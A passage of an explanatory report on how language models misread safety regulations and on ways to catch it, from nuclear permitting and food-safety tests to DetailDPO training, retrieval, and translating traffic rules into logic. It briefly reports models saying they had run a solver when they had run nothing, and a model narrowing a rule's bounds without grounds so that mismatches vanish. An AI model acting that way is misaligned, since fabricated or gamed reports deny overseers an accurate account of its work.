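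They think review does not solve this, because people tend to trust automated output. Even a specialist would struggle to find a subtle error in convincing text, and a review careful enough to find it would probably take longer than writing the document. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to forbid generative AI in nuclear permitting altogether. Both authors support nuclear power. In a statement quoted in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra attributes its safety partly to the time people spend on licensing.

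The Energy Department responds that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". It expects specialists to spend less time drafting and more time refining and reviewing. It also sees an advantage in the tool's ability to point out missing or inconsistent information, which can survive several rounds of human review. The spokesperson blamed the preliminary source documents for gaps in the draft. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, says that AI should help workers do more and never replace them, and that the industry has too few people to meet its goals without AI.

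These replies do not fully answer the point about understanding, because a person can correct a text without learning as much as they would by writing it. How much that matters depends on what the model writes. In the department's trial, experts had already analysed the reactor, and Gordian rearranged their work for a different regulator. Most of the safety thinking was already done, though someone still had to understand the NRC's requirements. The objection is much stronger when a model produces the analysis itself. Sinha Roy and colleagues list accident analyses among the "repetitive tasks" that AI can automate, and engineers work out what could go wrong by writing those analyses.

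Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions, but those models worked from memory, while Gordian has the documents. They support the claim that review takes longer than writing with a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. That study involved software and the tools of early 2025, so it provides little evidence about licensing in 2026.

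The figures for the NuScale review work out to roughly eight pages an hour. At that pace, one person would need 26 hours to review 208 pages, and the tool would still save a great deal of time. If the reviewer instead opened every source and spent an hour on each page, the review would take 208 hours, or more than five working weeks. The time saved therefore depends on how closely people read, which the department has not reported.

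### Food-safety rules as software tests

The department's trial had one reviewer, while *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025), an experiment with Canadian food-safety rules, had ten and published their ratings. The researchers gave 30 legal provisions to two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model turned every provision into a specification in Gherkin, a format that programmers use to describe tests. "Given" introduces the situation, "When" an event and "Then" the result that must follow. Other software can run such a specification, so a mistake in it could become a check that a food producer's system applies every day.

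The reviewers were University of Ottawa students, from senior undergraduates to final-year doctoral candidates. They knew software testing but were not required to know food safety. Each reviewer rated 12 specifications, and two reviewers rated each specification, which gave 120 ratings per criterion.

| Criterion | Top rating | Second-best rating | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 75% | 20% | 5% |
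| Completeness | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Clarity | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| One purpose per scenario | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| Time saved | 68% | 24% | 8% |

Hassani and colleagues report that 94 percent of completeness ratings were high, but they count the two best ratings as high. The second-best rating means "only minor omissions", so in a quarter of cases the student thought something was missing. In a safety rule, a few missing words can be the condition on which everything else depends. The scores are also opinions, because the researchers had no correct specifications to compare with the models' output and did not time anyone. A student who overlooked an omission would have given the specification the top rating for completeness.

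One of the paper's own examples shows how easily that can happen. A provision on whole egg products requires them to meet a standard in another regulation, section B.22.034, *and* to stay within limits on egg solids or water and on bacteria. With S for the other standard, C for the composition limits and B for the bacteria limits,

product complies ⇔ S ∧ C ∧ B

Both models wrote tests for C and B, with all the numbers correct, but no test for S. Llama did not mention the other standard. Claude mentioned it only in the description at the top, which testing software does not run. An egg product could pass every test and still break the rule. Hassani and colleagues use the example to make a different point, that Llama mixed several purposes in one scenario.

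The students commented on occasional omissions and on invented content. A reviewer can catch invented content by noticing a suspicious sentence and looking for its source, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. To find the missing test for S, a reviewer has to start from the provision and look for each of its parts in the output. Most people probably start from the output instead, because that is what they have been asked to approve.

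The students' ratings also give a small hint of how much one reviewer can miss. They judged three specifications implausible, meaning physically or logically impossible. Both raters objected to one, but only one rater objected to each of the other two. The paper reports no statistically reliable differences between the paired raters, but its test checks whether one rater is consistently stricter than the other, and two equally strict raters can notice different problems.

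### How reviewers come to rely on the model

NASA researchers surveyed the literature on machine-written safety arguments in 2025 and found no study of how automation affects the people supervising it, according to Guerra and Khlaaf. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) also describes the direct evidence from nuclear regulation as limited. Stein, who works for the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre in Washington, draws instead on experiments in medicine and aviation, most of them with trained professionals.

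| Experiment | Help from the computer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians diagnosing written cases | Accurate model | 2.9 to 4.4 points higher |
| The same study | Systematically biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| The same study | Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |
| Hospital residents reading heart traces | Deliberately wrong output | Fell from 57% to 48% |
| Chest-pain cases | GPT-4 | Rose from 47% to 65% in one patient group and from 63% to 80% in another |

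Accurate help improved people's performance, but they did worse with wrong help than with no help. Across several controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Experts do this less often than novices, but they still do it. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, even though they had said beforehand that they would not.

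The percentages may not carry over to licensing review. The clinicians had to make a diagnosis and the pilots respond to an alarm, while a licensing reviewer has to compare two texts and usually has months rather than minutes. Stein expects that the extra time, the several layers of review and the duty to write down reasons will help. He also expects some new problems. Staff may stop checking the output when it has been right for months, and each member of a team may assume that someone else has checked it. In one experiment he cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had failed to flag.

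A better model can therefore leave more errors in the final document. If a model gets a share e of requirements wrong and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors, then

errors that remain = e × m

If a model misreads 5 percent of requirements and a wary reviewer misses 20 percent of its errors, 1 percent of requirements are still wrong after the review. A newer model might misread only 2 percent, but if the reviewer has come to trust it and misses 60 percent of its errors, 1.2 percent are still wrong. At most, this trust can leave all of the model's errors uncorrected, so a newer model that misread only 0.5 percent would leave fewer errors than the older model with its wary reviewer, even if nobody checked it.

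Developers often offer citations as a remedy for over-reliance. The closest evidence in Stein's survey concerns explanations, which made no statistically significant difference to clinicians using a biased model. Citations should do better than explanations because they lead to text that the model did not write. But they help only a reviewer who opens them and reads far enough to reach, for example, the note about fans in the confined-space rule. Each citation is also attached to a sentence in the output, so it cannot reveal a requirement that the output leaves out.

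A confident tone seems likely to make errors harder for reviewers to catch. Stein suggests that wrong output is more likely to mislead reviewers when it appears complete and authoritative, though he gives no measurements. In Wu and Xiao's test, a model's stated confidence did not indicate whether it had understood a common word that had been redefined.

### When the error enters the rule itself

In all these cases, a reviewer can go back to a correct regulation, but that may not be possible when a model drafts the regulation. ProPublica has reported that the US Transportation Department uses Google's Gemini to draft rules. A reviewer can compare such a draft with the statute behind it and with the officials' instructions to the model, but neither contains the rule's exact wording. If the model writes "should" where the officials wanted to impose a duty, the sentence is grammatical and contradicts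 no existing text.

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule for comment, so companies, unions and other readers may find the mistake. If they don't, the mistake becomes law, and a later model that reads the rule perfectly will repeat it. Such a mistake can last a long time. OSHA, for example, took until 1984 to revoke the advisory provisions from its early years.

### What a reviewer needs to find a changed word

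A plain-text copy of Stein's conference slides contains the statement "explanations solve the problem", but his paper and the next statement on the same slide both contradict it. The conversion to plain text presumably dropped a word such as "don't". The remaining sentence is fluent and plausible, so a reader who sees nothing else has no reason to doubt it. Comparing it with the original slide reveals the error in seconds.

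Putting the source beside the output works best when the reviewer sees the whole paragraph of the regulation, with its notes, exceptions and definitions, in the original layout. If the reviewer gets only the passage that the search program gave the model, the reviewer won't see any notes that were missing from the model's input.

Even with the source at hand, a reviewer who reads the model's answer first may look for confirmation of it. Stein recommends forming a view before seeing the output. For a safety rule, the reviewer could list the regulation's limits, units, scopes, obligation words, conditions and exceptions before opening the model's answer. For the hydrogen store, that list would contain "70 MPa" and "certified operators above 50 MPa". The model's answer has 75 MPa instead of 70 and omits the operator requirement, so the reviewer could see the omission by comparing the answer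 with the list.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many errors both have missed. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of them are the same, then

total number of errors ≈ (a × b) / c

Suppose two reviewers check the same text and find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common. Multiplying 12 by 10 and dividing by 6 gives an estimate of 20 errors in total. Together the reviewers have found 16 different errors, so about four remain. This formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If both tend to overlook missing exceptions, the true number is higher. An organisation can test for this by planting a few known errors, including omissions, and counting how many its reviewers catch. Stein mentions that exposing pilots to deliberate failures in training works better than only warning them that failures are possible,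 so planted errors might also keep reviewers alert.

All this takes time, and an employer that adopted a model to save time may be reluctant to spend it on review. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to list the details of one requirement would spend about 17 hours on a hundred requirements before reading the model's draft. A company could limit the full procedure to requirements whose misreading could injure someone and check a random sample of the rest. It would have to choose the high-risk requirements from the regulation, because a list drawn from the draft would leave out whatever the model had omitted.

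## Methods that reduce misreading, and what they leave

Careful review takes hours, so it helps if fewer errors reach the reviewer and software has already found the obvious ones. Developers can train the model differently, control what it reads, check what it writes or improve the regulation. Each method misses some kinds of error, and those errors matter as much as the measured gains.

### Training on answers that differ in one detail

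Liu and colleagues, who built DetailBench, also developed a training method called DetailDPO. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model to prefer one answer to another. Software changes one detail in a correct answer. It may move a limit by 10 to 20 percent, swap a unit without converting the number, widen or narrow a scope, weaken an obligation word, or alter or drop a condition. The model then trains on 10,000 pairs, each containing a correct answer and its altered version.

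For each pair, let π be the probability that the model now gives an answer and π₀ the probability it gave before training. The training minimises a loss:

Δ = log[π(correct) / π₀(correct)] − log[π(wrong) / π₀(wrong)]

loss = −log σ(0.1 × Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Δ rises as the correct answer gains on the wrong one, and when it reaches 10, the loss is 0.31.

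The log-probability of an answer is the sum of one term per token. Suppose preference training pairs the correct answer, "pressure shall not exceed 70 MPa", with a wrong answer that differs only in having 80. The terms for "pressure shall not exceed" are identical and cancel out. The terms for "MPa" differ slightly because different numbers precede it. Most of the difference comes from the number, so the training has most effect there. In ordinary preference training, the rejected answer differs in many words, and the model gets little indication of which word was wrong.

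Liu and colleagues' proof of this effect assumes that unchanged tokens contribute little, so their measurement is better evidence. They found that the training signal was on average 3.8 times as strong at a changed token as at an unchanged one, compared with 1.1 times in ordinary preference training. But they estimate that only 1 to 5 percent of the tokens in a text are changed, so the unchanged ones could still contribute more in total.

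The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the share of the model's quotations that match the source.

| Method | Detail error rate | Matching quotations |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.28 | 35% |
| Retrieval, no special training | 0.23 | 44% |
| Training on correct answers only | 0.19 | 51% |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.15 | 59% |
| DetailDPO | 0.11 | 68% |

Ordinary preference training accounts for 13 of the 17 points of improvement, and the one-detail pairs add the other 4. Those 4 points are a real gain, since results varied by only about a point between training runs. For the 72B model, the rate fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but there is no published result for ordinary training on that model, so the pairs' contribution is unknown.

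Retrieval helped much less than DetailDPO, but the comparison was uneven. The retrieval setup used a simple keyword search that returned five passages, and it gave them to a model without DetailDPO training. A developer could combine the two methods, but the published comparison did not test this.

The training also seems to carry over to other subjects. Without further training, the 7B model's error rate fell from 0.26 to 0.15 on financial filings and from 0.24 to 0.14 on clinical guidelines.

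DetailDPO does not directly teach a model to notice a missing requirement, because every wrong answer in the training pairs contains all the requirements, with one detail changed. The pairs also don't cover clauses that the model reports correctly but combines wrongly, such as the six conditions of the confined-space exception. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which most users of commercial models don't have.

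### Quotations that software can match

A developer can require the model to quote the passage that supports each statement, and use software to check that the quotation appears in the regulation. This check catches invented paragraphs, such as §1910.146(m).

Even after DetailDPO training, about a third of the quotations did not match their source. Liu and colleagues accept a quotation if it is identical to the source or if a program that compares meanings scores its similarity at 0.9 or higher. The second criterion is risky for safety rules because a quotation that changes 70 to 75 could well pass. Requiring an identical match, apart from spaces and line breaks, would catch the error.

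One of the paper's examples shows that a quotation can match the source without supporting the whole claim. The model writes that operators need a certificate above 50 MPa and quotes "must hold valid certification" as support. The quotation covers the duty but not the 50 MPa condition, so it would still match if the model had written 40 or 60. Elsewhere, the paper quotes what appears to be the same passage with "shall" instead of "must". Both words create a duty, but unless the passages come from different versions of the document, one of the quotations is not verbatim.

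Matching a quotation to the regulation's text proves that the passage exists, but the model may still have misunderstood it or missed an exception. For example, a model could answer that a fan eliminates the hazard in a tank, quoting paragraph (c)(7) accurately but leaving out the note that contradicts this answer.

### Retrieval that follows links

To bring in such a note, the search program has to follow the links between clauses. Software can find some of these links easily. Cross-references in the Virginia traffic code have a fixed format, so *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) could detect them automatically and give the model the sections they pointed to. A note under a paragraph or a defined term in the middle of a sentence has no such format, so a person has to record the link.

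A knowledge graph stores these links as labelled connections, such as "defines", "is an exception to" or "amends", between items such as paragraphs and defined terms. A search that finds paragraph (c)(7) can then also retrieve everything connected to it. The graph also needs dates for amendments so that the program can select the wording in force.

As with the braking regulation, a developer has to set a cutoff, because the amount of text grows quickly with each step. If every clause links to three others, following the links for three steps brings in up to 40 clauses (1 + 3 + 9 + 27).

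In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) built a graph from 68,681 US aviation accident records, with about 206,000 items and 137,000 connections. Language models translate each question into a database query and then answer from the results. The researchers claim better accuracy than a model working alone but give no figure. The graph contains accident data rather than regulations, so it shows only that the technique is feasible.

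In one example, a user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles airport. The query filtered by manufacturer and location and returned two records. But the table of results included neither detail, so the model answered that it could not tell whether the records matched the request. A program that retrieves safety rules should therefore give the model each clause with the reason for retrieving it, for example that the clause is an exception to (c)(7).

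Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that a query can be valid but incomplete when a question requires several steps. Their system also compares names to find duplicates, such as "737-800" and "Boeing 737-800", and flags pairs with a similarity above 0.8 to be merged by hand. With regulations, it could flag two editions of a standard for merging even though they differ in a single limit.

### Fixed fields and ordinary software

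Instead of a paragraph of prose, a model can fill in a form for each requirement, with separate fields for the limit, unit, scope, obligation word, condition and quotation. Ordinary software can then do the checks that need no judgment. For the hydrogen store, it could:

- reject a limit of 75 MPa because the quotation contains 70
- reject 70 bar because the quotation has MPa
- convert the plant's pressure and the limit to the same unit and compare them
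- flag a form with no condition if the quoted sentence contains "if", "when" or "unless"

Leaving the comparison to software gives the model no opportunity to get the arithmetic wrong.

Structured output alone does not prevent errors. All the models in DetailBench already produced it, so their detail error rates measure how often they fill in fields wrongly when no program checks the entries against the source.

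These checks also depend on the quotation. The confined-space rule gives both oxygen limits in one phrase, so both numbers would appear in the quotation even if a model swapped them. To catch the swap, the software would need a further rule that the minimum must be lower than the maximum. The software could not detect that a correctly copied 110 MPa comes from a standard for another type of tank. If the model never created a form for the operators' certificate, the software would have nothing to check.

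### Translating traffic rules into logic

Automated vehicles have to obey traffic law, so researchers translate traffic rules into logic that software can compare with a vehicle's behaviour. The basic form in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) is

□(premise → conclusion)

where □ means "always". Other symbols express time, including ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". A solver, a program that applies logical rules exactly, can then check whether a particular action breaks the rule. Like the forms, this removes the model from the final judgment, but it can also handle exceptions and combined conditions.

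The difficult step is translating rules into formal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules about solid white lines that German courts had derived. The model had to write each rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. It got 15 right when the prompt first had it identify the parts of the rule and describe the road scene, compared with 12 when it was given the original text and 19 worked examples.

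That difference could easily be due to chance, because the staged prompt did better on four rules and worse on one. Given only the examples, GPT-4.1 made the familiar mistake of replacing "or" with "and", in a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. With either prompt, it failed on a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, which is also a familiar kind of mistake.

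Other studies have found better and worse results. *TR2MTL* (2024) reached about 73 percent on traffic rules with GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from real aerospace systems. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7 percent of its system's formulas were well formed but only 27.8 percent had the right meaning.

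| Text | System | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Short robot instructions without ambiguous timing (Saha and colleagues) | NeuroSTAR | 96% |
| German white-line rules (Zin and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, staged prompt | 75% |
| Traffic rules (*TR2MTL*) | GPT-4 | 73% |
| Aerospace requirements (*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*) | GPT-4o | 44% |
| Sentences that need context (*NeuroNL2LTL*) | Specialised system | 28% |

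The structure of a rule seems to affect mistranslation more than its length does. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that measures of logical complexity, such as how deeply the time conditions are nested, predicted mistranslation more consistently than word count did. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the researchers had rated one requirement with many parts as hard, but all the models got perfect scores on it because its structure was straightforward. Exceptions within exceptions are therefore a greater concern than long lists.

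### A correct proof from a wrong rule

The most ambitious traffic test used 108 sections of the Virginia code, with an average length of 273 words. Saha and colleagues present one formula as an example of their system's strengths. It covers drivers who are approached by an emergency vehicle. They must pull over as quickly as conditions permit and wait until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. With E for an approaching emergency vehicle, O for an officer directing traffic and S for a car stopped at the roadside clear of any junction, the formula is

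□[(E ∧ ¬O) → ◇(S ∧ ((S U (¬E ∨ O)) ∨ □S))]

A driver who ignores an ambulance, continues for an hour and then parks at the roadside would satisfy the formula. The driver has "eventually" stopped, and by then no emergency vehicle is approaching, so the waiting condition is also met. A solver would apply the formula correctly and find no violation.

The paper's test of the translations cannot detect this kind of mistake. For each formula, software generated one sequence of events that breaks it, and people judged whether those events also break the law. They judged that the events did for 89 of 106 formulas, or 84 percent. A driver who never pulls over breaks both the ambulance formula and the statute, so the formula can pass despite the mistake. The test can detect that a formula forbids something lawful, but not that it permits something unlawful, which is usually the more dangerous error.

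The translations also often lost distances and speeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had compiled a list of 352 basic facts for the formulas to use, but the list omitted many limits in feet or miles per hour. A section that defines aggressive driving by listing specific behaviours became, in effect, "never drive aggressively". A vehicle cannot apply that rule unless another system decides what counts as aggressive.

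*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a clean result from a wrong formula gives false assurance. People can also miss such mistakes. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four legal statements into code, and three of the translations were accepted as correct but later found to be wrong. One of these, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude.

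In the confined-space tank example, one extra assumption changes the solver's answer. The solver starts with the rule "hazards eliminated → no permit" and the fact "fan running". It tests whether "no permit" follows by searching for a case in which both hold but a permit is still needed. It finds one in which the fan is running but the hazards remain, so "no permit" does not follow. If the model also writes "fan running → hazards eliminated", no such case exists, and the solver proves that the tank needs no permit.

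Models often add assumptions that the text doesn't support. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged directly, it accepted an unsupported statement in 20.3 percent of all examples. When it instead translated the text into formal logic for the solver Z3 to judge, the rate fell to 3.9 percent. The other four models also improved.

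Part of this improvement may come from examples that received no answer. With the solver, 25.5 percent of Claude's results were wrong, but the listed misclassifications add up to only 12 percent. The rest were presumably programs that did not run. For a safety question, a failed program is better than an unsupported "yes", because the user can see that something went wrong.

When Wang and colleagues told the models to run the solver, they reported results without having run anything, so the surrounding software should start the solver and record its output.

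### Limits tightened without grounds

Some developers restrict a model to a grammar, a fixed set of symbols and ways of combining them, so that software can read every rule the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, presented in April 2026) tested this with a rule for an automated driving system. The rule was meant to identify conditions in which the car stays in its lane, but it did not match the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated runs. Eight model variants revised the rule, and all eight removed every mismatch.

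Some of the revisions were unjustified. One model changed 0 < x to 0 < x < 8, although nothing in the car's stated operating conditions supported the 8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rule scored 0.2 out of 1 for staying within the given conditions, but its explanation scored 1.0. GPT-5 in Thinking mode scored 1.0 for its rule and 0.5 for its explanation, so a reviewer who relied on the explanations would have preferred the worse rule.

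The perfect agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Under the paper's definitions, a rule gives no verdict on a run outside its bounds. If such runs do not count as disagreements, a model can remove a disagreement by narrowing the rule to exclude the run.

Tighter bounds are not always safer. Narrowing a rule that identifies safe conditions means that fewer situations count as safe, but narrowing one that identifies dangerous conditions removes warnings. Gaaloul and colleagues worked from simulations, not regulations, but a model could make the same error when translating a regulation. A grammar cannot prevent it, since 0 < x < 8 is as well formed as 0 < x. Checking that every number in a formula appears in the source would catch the 8.

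### Several readings, and declining to answer

If a misreading is partly random, asking again or asking another model can reveal it. Saha and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each translate every Virginia section into a formula at two levels of randomness. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25 percent of the sections, compared with 87 percent of a set of short robot instructions.

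Software can show where two formulas differ by finding a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects. A model then judges which formula is right about that sequence, an easier task than translating the whole section. The models revise their formulas and repeat the process. The system eventually settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections.

But by then each model had seen all the other formulas, so the readings were no longer independent. Kimi K2.5 was also the judge. If all four formulas agree at the start, the system accepts them without further checks. Saha and colleagues recognise that all four could be wrong in the same way, but in their tests this was much less likely than all four being right.

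The results for the white-line rules are less encouraging. Besides the two prompts described above, Zin and colleagues tried a version of the rules in simplified English. A majority vote among the three approaches would get 14 of the 20 rules right, one fewer than the staged prompt alone. All three were right on seven rules and all three were wrong on three. A system that accepted a translation only when all three approaches agreed would therefore accept the seven correct ones, plus up to three wrong ones if the wrong translations happened to match.

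These approaches all used the same model, but different models can also make the same errors. In the aviation test by Brooker and Hughes, nearly all the models followed common practice on safety cones instead of the manual. All five models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to accept statements that the text did not fully support. A second model is therefore likely to help most with random slips and least where a rule differs from common practice.

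A system that declined to answer whenever the first four readings disagreed would still send three-quarters of the Virginia sections to a person. Using a solver is a more principled way to decline, because it can show that the text does not settle the question. But a system with a solver also declines when the translation has lost part of the text's meaning. With the solver, Claude failed to recognise a supported statement in 5.4 percent of all examples, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 27.3 percent.

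### Clearer source text

Some errors come from the wording of the rule. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a test sentence so garbled that the researchers could not work out its meaning even when they had the correct answer. Ordinary sentences can also be unclear. For example, "First go to A, then go to B" may or may not forbid visiting B before A.

Saha and colleagues removed sentences with this kind of ambiguity from two test sets and replaced a few unclear references such as "there". Their system's accuracy rose from 88 to 96 percent on one set and from 76 to 100 percent on the other. The remaining sentences may also have been simpler, so clearer wording alone would probably achieve less. But the gains suggest that many apparent misreadings were reasonable readings of unclear text.

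Controlled languages allow only certain words and sentence patterns, but their sentences can still be ambiguous. The confined-space exception, for example, might begin "The permit duties do not apply only if all six of these conditions are true", and a reader could take "not apply only if" in two ways. "If any of these six conditions is false, the permit duties apply" is safer.

Zin and colleagues based their simplified English on Logical English, a controlled language, but did not follow its grammar strictly. GPT-4.1 got 11 rules right with the simplified text and 12 with the original, a difference they attribute partly to missing context. The difference is too small to count against controlled languages in general, but it suggests that rewriting a rule in regular sentences is not enough if the rewrite leaves out what the reader is supposed to know.

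Regulators could also publish their rules in a form that software can read directly. Zin and colleagues mention LegalRuleML, a format that explicitly labels obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a proposal for a machine-readable Digital Highway Code. Users would then no longer need a model to translate the rules. But somebody would still have to write the official version, and a mistake in it would reach every user at once. Some terms are also hard to encode. GPT-4.1 turned a safe following distance into a condition called "safe_distance" without specifying how far that is, and the confined-space rule's requirement for "timely" rescue would have the same problem.

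### One confined-space question, step by step

Suppose a supervisor asks, "A fan is running in the tank. Does a worker still need a permit to go in?" The table combines the methods into one process.

| Step | What happens | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow links | The search finds (c)(7) and adds its note, the (c)(5) exception and the definitions | The missing note about fans | A clause that nobody linked |
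| Fill in forms | A model records each duty, condition and exception with a quotation | A blank condition field | A requirement without a form |
| Match the text | Software compares quotations, numbers and units with the regulation | An invented paragraph (m), or a wrong oxygen limit | A real quotation that does not support the answer |
| Translate twice | Two models write the rules in logic without seeing each other's work, and software compares them | "Fan running → hazards eliminated", if only one model writes it | A mistake that both models make |
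| Run the solver | It applies the rules to the known facts and lists any that are missing | An exemption granted before all six conditions are known | A false fact |
| Human review | A safety officer reads the full paragraphs before seeing the answer | A shared misreading or a missing requirement | Whatever the officer also overlooks |

The fan does not eliminate the hazard, so the employer cannot reclassify the tank because of it. But (c)(5)(i) may still exempt the employer from most of the permit procedure. The solver therefore returns "undecided" and prompts the supervisor for information on the six conditions, such as whether bad air is the only hazard and whether the employer has the required data. If the supervisor confirms five of them but has no records, the permit duties apply.

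The order of the steps matters because the later ones depend on what the search finds. If the search misses the note about fans, both models can make the same unsupported assumption, and the solver will then confirm their mistake. If the search finds the note, the models are less likely to make that assumption, and the officer can see why it is wrong.

The process also needs retesting whenever the model or the regulation changes. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends fixed sets of questions for this. These questions should include the one about the fan and versions of it in which the records are missing or the tank has a second hazard.

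The facts need to be checked as carefully as the rules. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for criminal cases in which two agents extract the facts independently before a solver compares a drug quantity with the legal threshold. Independent extraction helps when the facts are in a document. But if the supervisor says that bad air is the only hazard and forgets the mixing blades at the bottom of the tank, both agents will record the same false fact. Every quotation will match, the solver will correctly apply the exception, and the worker will enter without an attendant outside. Someone therefore has to inspect the tank to check the supervisor's account.
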